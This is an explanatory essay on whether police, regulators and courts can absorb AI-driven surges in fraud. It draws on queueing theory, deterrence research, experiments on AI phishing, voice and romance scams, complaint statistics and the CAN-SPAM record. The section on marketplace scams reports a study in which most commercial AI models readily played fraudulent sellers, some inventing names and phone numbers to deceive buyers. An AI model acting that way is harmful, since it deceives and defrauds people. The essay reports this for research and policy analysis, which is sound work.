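# Can courts and enforcement agencies absorb AI-driven surges in fraud volume?

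## How a fraud report becomes a court case, and where capacity runs out

Fraud means getting money or property from people by deceiving them. Examples include fake investments, false invoices, callers who pose as the victim's bank, and loans taken out in a stranger's name. Police and prosecutors pursue fraud as a crime and can send offenders to prison. Consumer-protection agencies, such as the US Federal Trade Commission, sue over much of the same conduct in civil courts, where they can win money and court orders but cannot send anyone to jail. Both routes depend on staff time, which is scarce. Detectives have to read bank statements, lawyers have to draft charges, and a judge can hear only one trial at a time.

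Offenders increasingly escape that limit. Software that writes messages, imitates voices and keeps up a conversation lowers the marginal cost of a scam, which is what the offender pays to make one more attempt. An agency's marginal cost is the cost of handling one more case, and most of that is still staff time. Whether agencies can absorb a surge depends on how a report moves through them and on what "absorb" means.

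### From the report to the verdict

A man sends £3,000 to a caller posing as his bank's security team. Banks and police class this as authorised push payment fraud because he made the transfer himself, under deception. He rings the police or fills in a form on a national reporting site. At this stage, called intake, a call handler or web page records his story, the caller's number and the account that received his money.

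Analysts, usually with the help of software, then choose which reports to investigate, a step called triage. They look at the size of the loss, how vulnerable the victim is, whether the same account appears in other reports, and whether any lead points to someone the police could arrest. Most reports go no further. If a report passes triage, a detective asks the bank for records, often under a court order. The money has probably passed through several accounts in other people's names, and each account requires another request and another wait. If the bank is abroad, the request goes through foreign authorities and can take many months.

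Once the detective has a suspect, a prosecutor decides whether to charge. The evidence has to be strong enough to convince a court beyond reasonable doubt. The prosecutor must also give the defence any material that might help it, which in a fraud case can mean reading through seized phones and laptops. Most defendants plead guilty, but the rest need a trial, with a judge, lawyers on both sides, a courtroom and often a jury. Finally, the court can order the offender to repay the money, and financial investigators then have to find funds or assets to cover it. The man's bank may have refunded his £3,000 long before then, or he may never get it back.

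A regulator handles the same report differently. The Federal Trade Commission adds it to a database and does not pursue the man's loss individually. Staff lawyers look for many complaints about one company, demand documents from it, and ask the commissioners to vote on a lawsuit. In court the agency has to show only that its account is more likely true than not. It can ask the judge to freeze assets at the start, and many defendants settle. The agency collects what it can and sends out refunds. The civil route therefore groups victims from the beginning, but it requires a defendant the agency can identify and locate.

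Cases drop out at every stage between the offence and the sentence, a loss criminologists call attrition. In England and Wales, as in the United States, only a small fraction of reported frauds reach court. The stage with the least capacity limits how many cases the whole system can complete, so hiring detectives adds no convictions if the courts are already full.

The sociologist Henry Pontell thought public budgets made this worse. In *Deterrence and System Capacity* (Pontell, 1979), he argued that when crime rises, the police get new money first, and their arrests then pile up before prosecutors and judges who got no such increase. At the time, American police received almost twice as much money as courts and prisons combined. In *System Capacity and Criminal Justice* (Pontell, 1982), he added that citizens report more crimes when police solve more of them, and that tougher sentences fill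 the prisons.

### Four things "absorb" can mean

The easiest standard to meet is recording every report. A web form can handle ten times the traffic with little extra staff, and the records have some value even if nobody acts on them immediately.

A harder standard is to investigate a steady share of reports, so that a victim's chance of getting a detective does not depend on how many other people lost money to fraud that year. But offenders care more about conviction than investigation, and agencies can open more investigations without securing more convictions. Keeping the risk of punishment steady is therefore a separate standard, and it is usually more expensive to meet.

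Victims would probably judge agencies by another test, which is whether losses stay down. Agencies can pass it without a trial if an intermediary blocks offenders. An intermediary is a bank, telephone carrier, host or platform that many offenders need and that can block them. A country might record every fraud report, investigate a shrinking share, convict almost nobody and still see losses fall because its banks hold back suspicious payments. Losses can also rise while the courts are busy.

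### Queues and discards

An agency with more cases than it can finish either lets some wait or drops some. Outsiders can easily miss the cases it drops.

Start with waiting. Throughput is the number of cases a body can finish in a given period with the staff, rules and tools it has; the backlog is the cases it has received but not finished. A result called Little's law ties the backlog to delay:

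L = λW

Here L is the average number of unfinished cases, λ (lambda) is the average number arriving per month, and W is the average number of months each one spends in the system. If ten cases arrive a month and each takes six months, the backlog is sixty. The law holds for almost any system that is stable over the long run, regardless of the order in which it handles cases.

For the delay itself, the simplest model has one server, say a single judge. Cases arrive at random, the time each one needs varies at random around an average, and nobody gives up and leaves. If the judge can finish μ (mu) cases a month, the average time from arrival to completion is

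W = 1/(μ − λ)

With a judge who can finish ten cases a month, the numbers run as follows.

| Capacity in use | Arrivals per month | Average time to finish | Average backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | half a month | 4 cases |
| 95% | 9.5 | 2 months | 19 cases |
| 99% | 9.9 | 10 months | 99 cases |

Arrivals differ by less than a quarter between the top and bottom rows, but the delay differs by a factor of twenty. The judge works at the same speed throughout, about three days a case. Above ten arrivals a month, the formula no longer applies because the queue never settles. At twelve a month, the queue grows by two cases a month until the surge ends. Real courts have many judges, which makes the rise in delay less steep, but delays still increase sharply as spare capacity runs out.

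Suppose a fraud squad with the same capacity closes any report it cannot start on promptly. It closes at least two reports a month if twelve arrive, and at least forty if fifty arrive. Waits stay short and the backlog stays small, so the problem does not show up in any measure of delay. It shows up only in the share of reports the squad investigates, which falls to at most a fifth when fifty arrive.

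When courts have more cases than they can hear, they mostly make them wait, because a judge cannot refuse a properly charged case for lack of capacity. Police and regulators have far more freedom to drop cases. A surge in fraud may therefore barely affect court waiting times, because the extra cases never reach court.

A middle course is to put less work into each case. Pontell described prosecutors with heavy caseloads choosing cases where a guilty plea will come quickly, dropping difficult ones and bargaining over most of the rest. Fraud cases are likely to fare badly under this approach because most are difficult. But dropped cases don't prove that the system is full, because Pontell also cited studies that found the same shortcuts in courts with light caseloads, where lawyers who had worked together for years preferred to settle.

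### Expected punishment and the overload hypothesis

Discarded cases matter to more people than their victims if offenders notice them. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, gave economists their usual way of thinking about this. A would-be offender compares what crime offers with what he could get by other means. The number of offences then depends on p, the probability of conviction, on f, the punishment for those convicted, and on everything else, such as honest wages. For someone indifferent to risk, only the product counts:

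expected punishment = p × f

A 5 per cent chance of a £20,000 penalty weighs the same as a certain £1,000.

In the simplest form of Becker's model, the work of police and courts equals p, the probability of conviction, multiplied by the number of offences. If offences rise fivefold and p stays the same, convictions also rise fivefold, and total costs rise about fivefold unless each conviction becomes cheaper. Becker noted that wages made up 85 to 90 per cent of American police costs in the 1960s, so there was little room to make convictions cheaper.

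A government could instead raise f, the severity of punishment. In theory this saves money, because the government can convict a few people and punish them harshly. Becker thought this low cost helped explain why penalties were harsh and convictions rare in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. He also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the penalty seems far too harsh. Offenders also seem to respond more to p, the probability of conviction, than to f. Durlauf and Nagin find substantial evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime, but they think deterrence does not easily justify the current severity of American sentences.

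If capacity stays fixed while offences rise, p falls. If offenders respond to the lower p, offences rise again. This loop is enforcement overload, which the criminologist Mark Kleiman called "enforcement swamping". In *When Brute Force Fails* (2005), he compared offenders to prey animals, which find safety in numbers. As a result, the same place with the same police can settle at either few offences with a high risk for each, or many offences with a low risk for each. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, likewise found more than one stable outcome when a government fixes enforcement resources in advance and cannot increase them later.

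The evidence for the loop is patchy. The loop requires both that more crime lowers the risk of punishment and that lower risk produces more crime. A simple correlation between high crime and low arrest rates cannot show which of these effects is present, and it may reflect neither. *Why Do Increased Arrest Rates Appear to Reduce Crime* points out that errors in counting crime can produce the same pattern. A city that overcounts its crimes will report a higher crime rate and a lower arrest rate, even if the actual numbers of crimes and arrests haven't changed.

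Wilson and Boland, in *The Effect of the Police on Crime*, used 1975 data from 35 large American cities to try to separate the effect of crime on arrests from the effect of arrests on crime. Where each patrol unit had more crimes to deal with, police made arrests for a smaller share of robberies. Where that share was higher, there were fewer robberies. Treating the second finding as an effect of arrests depends on their assumption that aggressive patrolling affects robbery only through arrests. Sullivan (1985) fitted a model with both effects to seven types of crime and found that it held only for robbery.

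*Deterrence, Overload, and Incapacitation* (Geerken and Gove, 1977) compares overload with two rival explanations, deterrence and incapacitation (people in prison cannot offend outside it). Each predicts a different pattern across types of crime. Deterrence fit the data best overall, but the data had many problems. This is evidence against overload as the full explanation, but weaker evidence against the loop, which only works if punishment deters crime.

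A more recent study, *Crime Clearance and Temporal Variation in Police Investigative Workload*, measured police workload day by day using American reports of serious violent crime from 2007. It found that when workload per officer was 10 per cent higher, the rate of solving open cases was about 4.1 per cent lower. If that relation held for much larger increases, five times the workload would cut the rate roughly in half, whereas in a department with no spare capacity it would fall to a fifth. Officers can evidently absorb some extra work. The study doesn't show whether fraud squads could do the same, and violent crime is where police are least willing to let cases go.

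The loop also may not matter for fraud. Wilson and Boland describe earlier work in Florida in which more arrests went with less crime only where police solved at least 30 per cent of reported offences. Fraud squads solve a far smaller share. Pontell, looking at California's counties from 1966 to 1974, concluded that punishment was already too unlikely to deter much. If so, making a tiny risk even smaller may not change what offenders do, and cheap software would drive the surge without overload adding to it.

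### Too many cases, or cases nobody could solve

Police may solve few frauds because the offender used a false name, a rented bank account and a phone line in another country. If so, they would still solve few if staff had half the caseload. Wilson and Boland argue that arrests generally depend on citizens who report crimes, offer information and identify suspects, and that police have little control over this. Fraud victims are less able to identify a suspect than robbery victims because they often haven't met the offender.

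This objection must be right about some frauds, but studies of robbery and violence cannot show how many. The effects of anonymity and caseload are also harder to separate than the objection assumes, because a case that crosses a border often takes more time without being hopeless. A detective with ten files may send a request to a foreign bank and pursue it for six months, while one with a hundred will close the case and record that there were no leads. The practical test is whether prosecutions rise when staff numbers do. If so, lack of time was at least part of the problem.

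### Concentrating enforcement

Kleiman proposed that overloaded authorities stop spreading their effort evenly. He gave a two-person example in a Volokh Conspiracy blog post, *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009). Al and Bob each face a rule that costs $10 to obey. The penalty for breaking it is $15, and the authorities can punish only one person per round. Al chooses first. If both break the rule, each has a one-in-two chance of punishment, so the expected cost is $7.50, less than the $10 cost of obeying. Both therefore break it, and the authorities punish one of them every round.

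Doubling the capacity to punish would deter both Al and Bob, so no one would need punishing. Announcing that Al will get the penalty if both offend would have the same effect. Al is then certain to face the $15 penalty if he offends, so he obeys. Bob would then be the only offender and equally certain to be punished, so he obeys too. In principle, the list can include any number of people, since nobody wants to be the first offender on the list. In practice, Kleiman proposed concentrating enforcement on one group until its offending drops, then moving the freed staff to the next.

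*Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman, 2016) uses models to show that the same enforcement resources are more effective before an illicit market has grown than after.

Kleiman's method requires Al to know he is at the top of the list. *Insurance Fraud in Korea, Its Seriousness, and Policy Implications* recommends the method for false insurance claims, where it makes sense because an insurer knows its customers and can write to them. The paper cites research in which a letter about the penalties for fraud changed what claimants did. Agencies can't send such a letter to an unknown caller on another continent. They can still concentrate on a method, a bank account or a known gang, but they largely lose the ability to deter fraud with a threat alone, which would take few resources.

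### An invented example

Suppose a country has 10,000 frauds a year and staff for 500 prosecutions, each covering one offence, so that each offence has a 5 per cent chance of being prosecuted. If every prosecution ends in a conviction that costs the offender the equivalent of £20,000, the expected punishment per offence is £1,000, and a fraud that brings in £600 is not worth the risk.

Software then multiplies the offences by five while the staff stays the same. The risk of prosecution drops to 1 per cent and the expected punishment to £200, so the £600 fraud is now profitable and more people may try it. Restoring the expected punishment to £1,000 would take 2,500 prosecutions a year or a penalty of £100,000. The reporting site still records everything. If the average victim loses £1,000, total losses rise from £10 million to £50 million unless somebody stops the payments.

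Even where anonymity limits prosecutions, a surge in fraud can create a shortage of staff as well. Suppose only 5 per cent of frauds were solvable, so the original 500 prosecutions covered every case worth taking. After the surge, 2,500 cases are solvable, but there are still only enough staff to prosecute 500. Extra staff would be useless only if all the new frauds were untraceable.

If one prosecution could cover 200 linked offences, because the same gang ran them from the same accounts, 250 prosecutions would deal with all 50,000 frauds. Even ten linked prosecutions would make a difference. They would cover 2,000 offences, and the other 490 prosecutions would cover one each, for a total of 2,490, or almost exactly the old 5 per cent. Linked cases are bigger, though. If each takes as much work as twenty ordinary ones, the staff could handle only 300 ordinary cases alongside the ten linked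 ones. The total would then be 2,300 offences, or 4.6 per cent, still more than four times what the staff could manage one fraud at a time. The links mostly come from victims' reports that name the same account or phone number, including reports too small for anyone to investigate alone.

A linked prosecution deters only if the sentence or repayment order grows with the number of offences in the case. A gang that ran 200 frauds at £600 each has taken £120,000, so a single £20,000 penalty would leave it £100,000 ahead, even if that penalty were certain.

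## What AI has done to the cost and number of scams

The surge in the invented example rests on two assumptions: that software makes fraud cheaper to attempt, and that cheaper attempts lead to more frauds on the reporting site. Researchers have tested the first assumption with volunteers and real computing bills, and it holds up fairly well. The evidence for the second is much weaker and comes mostly from complaint figures that were not designed to measure the effect of AI.

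### The price of a convincing email

Phishing means sending messages that appear to come from a bank, an employer or someone else the recipient trusts, usually to get the recipient to open a link or hand over a password. Bulk phishing was cheap long before AI, but personalized phishing was expensive because somebody had to research each target and write a tailored email.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) automated spear phishing in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, who expected to receive targeted marketing, and randomly split them into four groups. In the group sent an ordinary phishing email, 12 per cent clicked the link. The rate was 54 per cent for emails written by human experts, and also for emails that an AI system researched, wrote and sent by itself. It was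 56 per cent when a person checked the AI's work first, but with about 25 people in each group, that difference is too small to be meaningful.

The team took about 34 minutes to research and write one such email by hand. That is nearly $20 of labour at the average American wage, or about $3 at the average Russian wage. The AI system did it for about four cents.

The gap is probably smaller in practice. The experts got their 54 per cent by sending everyone in their group the same invitation to join some research projects. This one well-aimed message did as well as individually tailored emails and took far less than 34 minutes per person. Heiding and colleagues expect a single message to do worse with a larger and more mixed audience, which is where automation should help most. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, also gave a much lower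 estimate of the manual work: 590 minutes for 112 people, or about five minutes each.

The 2024 study's estimate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable comes from a model. The researchers assumed that each successful fraud brings in $136, and they took the share of clicks that lead to money, 0.6 to 7.9 per cent, from legitimate online marketing. They also assumed that human experts spend half an hour on each email and senders of ordinary phishing spend a quarter of an hour. On those assumptions, ordinary phishing always pays worse than a regular job, which is hard to reconcile with how common it is. The researchers also left out the work of turning a click into money.

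Building the tool also costs an estimated $16,000. To earn that back, an attacker would need to target roughly 10,000 people at the middle conversion rate, or 54,000 at the lowest. But few offenders have to build their own tools. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) describes criminal marketplaces that sell phishing tools, fake trading platforms and chatbots for grooming victims.

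In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 108 older volunteers in California between one and three AI-written emails each, 268 in total. Twelve people (11 per cent) clicked. Nobody received a human-written email for comparison, so the result cannot show whether AI did better than a person would have. The volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails, which may have made them warier than usual. Clicking also does not necessarily lead to a financial loss. One of the twelve, a retired physician aged 85, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

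### Calls and long conversations

Telephone fraud has always needed one caller for each victim. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built a bot that phones people and talks to them ("vishing" is phishing by voice). They hired 240 people online to play employees of a made-up company, gave them some confidential information and had the bot try to get it from them. It succeeded with 52 per cent. The rate was 77 per cent among people who had received no warning about such calls and 33 per cent among those who had received the strongest warning.

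Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16. The participants were guarding invented secrets, so real bank customers, with their own money to lose, would surely give in less often. If they gave in a tenth as often, a success would cost roughly $5 to $12, still far less than the £3,000 that a caller posing as the bank might take. The calls would also have to get past the telephone carriers.

Romance-baiting scams take far more labour than a phone call. The fraudster befriends someone by text over weeks or months, then steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in these operations, most of them victims of trafficking held in compounds in Southeast Asia. In one division of about 300 staff in Myanmar, 87 per cent did nothing but find targets and win their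 trust, largely by typing from scripts.

The same researchers then tested whether an AI system could do that part. Twenty-two volunteers chatted by text every day for a week with two partners, one human and one AI, believing both were human. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46 per cent) did so for the AI, and about four (18 per cent) for the human. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

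The gaps are large, but the trial was very small. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not professionals with months of practice, and the two partners recommended different apps. Volunteers also sent the AI most of their messages, which gave it more chance to win them over. Even so, the AI kept up a friendship for a week with people who thought they were talking to a person, and that is most of the job the 87 per cent do.

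The compounds haven't replaced those workers, though, because trafficked workers earn almost nothing and still cost less than using AI to run the whole conversation. For now, AI makes each worker more productive. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish messages and draft replies. Some operations were testing whether one worker could run several chats at once.

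In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, published in November, Squire (2026) tested a short scam by asking ten commercial AI models to play the seller in a common marketplace fraud, where the item is free and the buyer only has to pay for delivery. Eight of the ten complied almost every time, though she used no special trick to get round their safeguards. Of 1,200 conversations, 61 per cent ended with the buyer paying in advance, at a cost of about 2.5 cents per payment. The buyers were also AI models, so the 61 per cent doesn't show how many people would pay. But the cost is a fair guide to what an offender would spend on the conversations, and the trial shows that ordinary commercial services can provide them.

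### Why scammers turned doubtful people away

In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued that scammers benefit when hardly anyone believes their well-known email about a stranded fortune in Nigeria. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but someone has to answer the replies, and most people who reply to a believable email will back out before they pay. An absurd email deters those people from replying, so the scammer spends his time on the few who are likely to pay.

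In outline, the scammer's profit is

profit = N × [d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C]

N is the number of people who get the email, and d is the share of them who would end up paying. A fraction t of those payers reply, as does a fraction f of everyone else. Each payer brings in G after costs, and each conversation that ends without payment costs C. When payers are rare, the cost of these wasted conversations dominates, because even a small f produces a great many of them.

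Much depends on C, as a hypothetical example shows. A scammer emails a million people, of whom 100 would each pay him $1,000. A believable email draws replies from 80 of those 100 and 1 per cent of the rest, while an absurd one draws replies from 50 of the 100 but only 0.01 per cent of the rest.

| Email | Payers who reply | Others who reply | Profit if a wasted conversation costs $20 | Profit if it costs 2 cents |
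|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 80 | about 10,000 | a loss of about $120,000 | about $79,800 |
| Absurd | 50 | about 100 | about $48,000 | about $50,000 |

Only the absurd email is worth sending when each conversation costs $20. If the cost falls to two cents, slightly more than Squire's conversations cost, the scammer does better with the believable email, and the same number of emails produces 80 victims instead of 50.

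The formula classifies people as those who would pay and those who wouldn't before anyone has talked to them. A patient conversation might persuade some who wouldn't otherwise pay. In Squire's trial, the only type of buyer who resisted was a guarded one who wanted to know whom he was dealing with, and the most willing AI sellers overcame even his resistance by inventing names and phone numbers.

Scammers still screen victims in the way Herley described where conversation is labour-intensive. Gressel and colleagues found that the compounds drop people early if they have little money, answer slowly or keep expressing doubts, because winning someone's trust takes weeks of work. If software did that work for pennies, scammers would have much less reason to drop anyone, including people with only a few hundred pounds to lose. Losses that small do not get through police triage individually, however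 large the total.

Some people reply to scammers just to waste their time. AI also makes this defence less effective, because a scammer who uses it doesn't have to pay someone to write the replies and so loses little when a conversation drags on.

But scammers have expenses besides conversation. Spam filters learn to block web domains that send too much mail, so Heiding and colleagues allowed a cent per email for buying new ones. In the romance scams, senior staff take over to extract the money, and insiders thought that stage too important to hand to a machine. Someone also has to launder the proceeds. If conversation becomes free, these other stages will limit how many victims a gang can handle.

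AI could also make police raids less effective. Police can find and raid a compound with hundreds of workers, but Gressel and colleagues point out that software spreads the work out and leaves less to raid.

### What the complaint figures count

None of this shows that offences have risen. Agencies have started to count complaints that mention AI, and so far the counts are small. In its first such count, for 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2 per cent of the roughly one million complaints it received that year, and about 4 per cent of the nearly $21 billion in reported losses.

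In Britain, City of London Police, the national lead force for fraud, counted 956 reports in the year to March 2026 in which victims identified AI as a factor, up from 193 the year before. Losses in those reports rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. The number of reports rose fivefold but is still small. Police Professional's *Rising cost of investment fraud revealed* (2026) gives 34,673 reports of investment fraud alone in 2025, with losses of £879.8 million. The 956 reports would be less than 3 per cent of that number even if all of them were about investment fraud.

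These labels must miss most of the AI that offenders use. Victims can report only what they notice, and a well-written message doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote it. If the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed are typical, nearly every recent romance-baiting scam from the compounds has involved ChatGPT at some stage, with no way for the victims to know. Victims notice more conspicuous uses of AI. Investment fraud makes up the largest share of the British AI reports, and these usually describe a video of a celebrity recommending a scheme. One victim learned that such a video was probably fake only after coming across warnings later.

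Police forces give far higher figures for AI use than victims do. An INTERPOL survey of 36 African member countries linked AI to more than half of cybercrime there. Officials' impressions are not a count either, and "linked to" could cover anything from a translated sentence to a fully automated scam. But the gap between the victims' 2 per cent and the officials' more than half shows how much the estimate depends on who decides whether AI was involved.

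The number of scams labelled as AI-driven can also rise without any change in crime. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of AI incidents depends on how readily people notice and report them, how widely people use AI, and how often its use does harm. Suppose that over the year British victims became twice as likely to recognise AI, and fraudsters used it two and a half times as widely. The count would rise fivefold even if each use of AI had become no more harmful. Some victims will also wrongly blame AI, for example when a human caller convincingly imitated a relative.

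Britain changed its reporting service in December 2025, when Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud, so the two years may not be strictly comparable.

Even better labels would not show how much AI has added to police workloads, because a fraud that involves AI might have happened anyway. City of London Police describe criminals using AI mainly to support existing types of fraud, and someone who once paid for a translator and now uses a chatbot may be running the same number of scams as before. The added workload depends on how many frauds would not have happened without AI, and no agency counts those.

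Overall totals also don't show how much AI has contributed to fraud. According to INTERPOL, reported fraud losses in the United States grew from nearly $4 billion in 2020 to $16.6 billion in 2024, but that period began almost three years before ChatGPT appeared. Losses in Singapore fell in 2025, even though AI tools were better and cheaper than ever. INTERPOL's alerts about fraud, which police forces use to ask one another for help, rose by 54 per cent between 2024 and 2025. These alerts measure police activity, however, and INTERPOL sees the rise partly as a sign that forces are co-operating better.

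### Where "4.5 times more profitable" came from

In the March 2026 press release for its fraud assessment, INTERPOL (2026) stated as a key finding that AI-enhanced fraud is "4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods", but gave no source. In the assessment itself, INTERPOL calls the figure an estimate and cites a 13 January blog post by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments and sells its software to banks and governments.

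The day after the post, the company's head of cyber threat intelligence explained the calculation to a US Senate committee. Many scammers buy their tools with cryptocurrency, which leaves a public record of the purchases. Chainalysis looked for scams with payments to vendors of AI tools, often Chinese sellers on the messaging app Telegram who offer software for faking faces, voices or text. Burns Koven (2026) reported in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* that scams with such payments took in an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for those without, a ratio of about 4.5.

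INTERPOL called the company's figure profit, but it was revenue, because nobody had subtracted what the scammers spent on staff, tools or laundering. The comparison group is also doubtful, because a gang that used ChatGPT every day and paid for it by card would count as having no link to AI.

The bigger problem is that large operations buy more of everything. Burns Koven's testimony contains good evidence of this, though she uses it to make a different point. By the same sort of comparison, scams that bought phishing kits were 688 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. This is probably because established gangs buy kits and small-time scammers don't, since a kit alone is unlikely to multiply anyone's takings by 688. The same could be true of face-swapping software. AI may account for some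 of the 4.5-fold difference, but the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of the gang's size.

Scams that paid for AI received about nine times as many transfers a day as the others (35.1 against 3.89), and their median daily revenue was also about nine times as high. If those figures are right, the two groups differ mainly in how many payments they receive, and hardly at all in the size of each payment. That would fit the idea that AI makes conversation cheaper and so lets a gang deal with more people at once, but it would fit equally well if the gangs that buy AI have more staff.

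Other Chainalysis figures have changed meaning when cited. Burns Koven estimated that cryptocurrency scams of every kind took at least $14 billion in 2025, and expected the total to pass $17 billion as the company identified more of the accounts involved. *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, attributes the whole $14 billion to impersonation scams that used AI. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (Ma, Yanai and colleagues, 2026) attributes over $17 billion to AI-enabled impersonation, apparently from the same estimate. Chainalysis can see payments that police cannot, so its figures are useful for deciding where to look, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much fraud AI has caused.

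### More messages, more victims, more money or more reports

"More fraud" can mean several kinds of increase, and they don't all affect the same people. If a gang sends ten times as many messages but no more people fall for them, spam filters and telephone carriers have more to block, while the police may notice nothing. The experiments make this kind of increase the most plausible, since they show how little an attempt costs.

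The experiments suggest that AI can persuade people about as well as a person can, and Herley's argument gives a reason to expect more victims from the same number of messages, but nobody has yet measured the effect outside a trial. More victims would mean more work for the staff who record and sort reports, though not necessarily for detectives.

Triage favours cases with larger losses, so a higher average loss sends more work to detectives, prosecutors and eventually courts, even when the number of reports stays the same. The evidence on whether AI raises the average loss is mixed. In the FBI's figures, the average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. In the British figures, the average loss in the AI reports was about £10,000, compared with about £25,000 for investment fraud in general. Both AI averages probably depend more on which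 kinds of fraud lead victims to notice AI than on how AI affects the size of a loss.

Reports can also increase without any more fraud. British reports of investment fraud rose by 31 per cent in 2025, and Police Professional notes that part of the rise reflects when victims realised they had been defrauded. A person who discovers this year that a scheme was fake adds to this year's reports, even if the money left their account long ago. Someone still has to read these late reports, and the older leads are harder for detectives to follow.

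How much work a rise in reports creates also depends on how many offenders are behind it. Ma and colleagues analysed 102,054 reports that Americans sent to a public scam tracker between February 2024 and October 2025. They linked more than 30 per cent of them to wider campaigns through shared phone numbers, email addresses or web domains. The largest campaign covered 3,809 reports and all 18 types of scam in their classification. That range may mean that several gangs were renting the same numbers from one supplier, and callers can also fake their numbers. A campaign therefore isn't necessarily a single case for a prosecutor, but it does give an investigator a single starting point for all the reports linked to it.

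AI makes some links between scam reports harder to find. When every victim gets a differently worded message, matching the text of reports no longer connects them, and filters that look for known phrases fail too. But offenders tend to reuse bank accounts, phone numbers and web domains, because they have to buy or rent each one.

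## Email spam: prosecutions, filters and payment banks

Email made junk advertising and fraud almost free to repeat long before chatbots existed. In the 2000s, advertising by post cost between $250 and $1,000 for every thousand people reached. A spammer could hire a service to send a million emails for less than $80, as Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues reported in *Spamalytics* (2008). Some spam was outright fraud, while some sold pills or fake watches that did arrive. Lawmakers, email providers and card networks tried to stop spam, and researchers measured the results of several attempts.

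### The CAN-SPAM Act

The US Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in 2003, and it took effect on 1 January 2004. The Act allowed unsolicited commercial email but required senders to identify themselves accurately, give a physical address and let recipients opt out of further messages. It also created five new federal crimes. According to Krebs on Security (2017), critics called it the "YOU-CAN-SPAM Act" because spammers didn't need permission to send email. The Act also stopped states from passing stronger anti-spam laws and gave individual recipients no right to sue.

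That left enforcement to federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet service providers. They brought more than 50 cases in the first two years, or about two a month, including 20 by the Federal Trade Commission, according to the FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005). By 2008, spammers were sending an estimated 120 billion messages a day.

Dividing the number of cases by the number of messages would make enforcement look more hopeless than it was, since a single spammer could send billions of messages and one successful case could stop them all. Finding the spammer was harder. After more than 60 spam cases, the FTC reported that investigators had to identify and locate the spammer, prove that he was legally responsible, and then collect money from him. By its estimates, 60 to 80 per cent of spam came from "zombies", ordinary people's computers that spammers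 had hijacked, so tracing a message often led to someone who did not know their computer was sending spam. Spammers also gave false details when they registered web domains.

### Did the law reduce spam?

The FTC concluded in its 2005 report that the Act was working. MX Logic, a filtering company, found that spam made up 67 per cent of the email it handled in the first eight months of 2005, down 9 per cent from a year earlier. AOL said its members had received 75 per cent less spam in 2004 than in 2003. FTC staff also checked 100 leading online shops and found that all offered an opt-out and 89 per cent honoured it.

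The shops were never the main problem, though, and better filters could explain most of the rest. In its press release, the FTC claimed that law enforcement had deterred spammers, but noted that technology might be the most useful tool against those who ignored the law. *Spam and the CAN-SPAM Act*, an expert report written for the FTC, found that the Act made unwanted email easier to block if the companies sending it complied. In *FTC says CAN SPAM is working. Are they kidding?* (2005), a blogger who ran a mail server reported no drop in the spam arriving there.

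The improvement in MX Logic's figures did not last. By late 2006, the company was seeing record volumes of spam, and its chief technology officer called the Act "a fairly big disappointment" in InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'*. By the company's count, the share of spam that complied with the Act had never exceeded 7 per cent, and it stayed below 1 per cent throughout 2006.

*An Empirical Assessment of the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2010) found that the Act had no observable effect on how much spam people sent and received, or on how much came from the United States. Kigerl also tested compliance with three of the Act's rules. Compliance with two did not change, and compliance with the third fell.

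His later study, *Deterring Spammers*, examined whether individual cases affected spam even if the Act as a whole did not. Kigerl grouped 5,490,905 spam emails by month and compared the monthly totals with 13 measures of enforcement drawn from news reports. In a summary for the LSE (2015), he explained that months with more trials and convictions were followed by months with less spam. Long jail terms were also associated with less spam, but short ones were associated with more. Fines, the Act's main penalty, showed no effect.

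Kigerl suggests that a brief detention makes the punishment look trivial and so emboldens other spammers. That is possible, but with 13 measures tested against one series of monthly totals, a pattern could easily appear by chance. Even if the link between convictions and spam is real, deterrence may not explain it. A few people sent a large share of all spam, so jailing one of them could reduce the total without deterring anyone else. That would still be a good reason to prosecute the largest senders.

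### Twelve million emails for one sale

To find out how spam made money, Kanich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one operator's control). Storm relayed its orders through some of the hijacked machines, so the researchers let it infect eight of their own and altered the orders that they relayed. The emails would have gone out anyway, but the links now led to a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. The copy took no payments, so the researchers counted a visit to the purchase page as a sale.

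| Stage | Number | Share of emails ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that Storm ordered its machines to send | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Emails that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Sales | 28 | 0.000008% |

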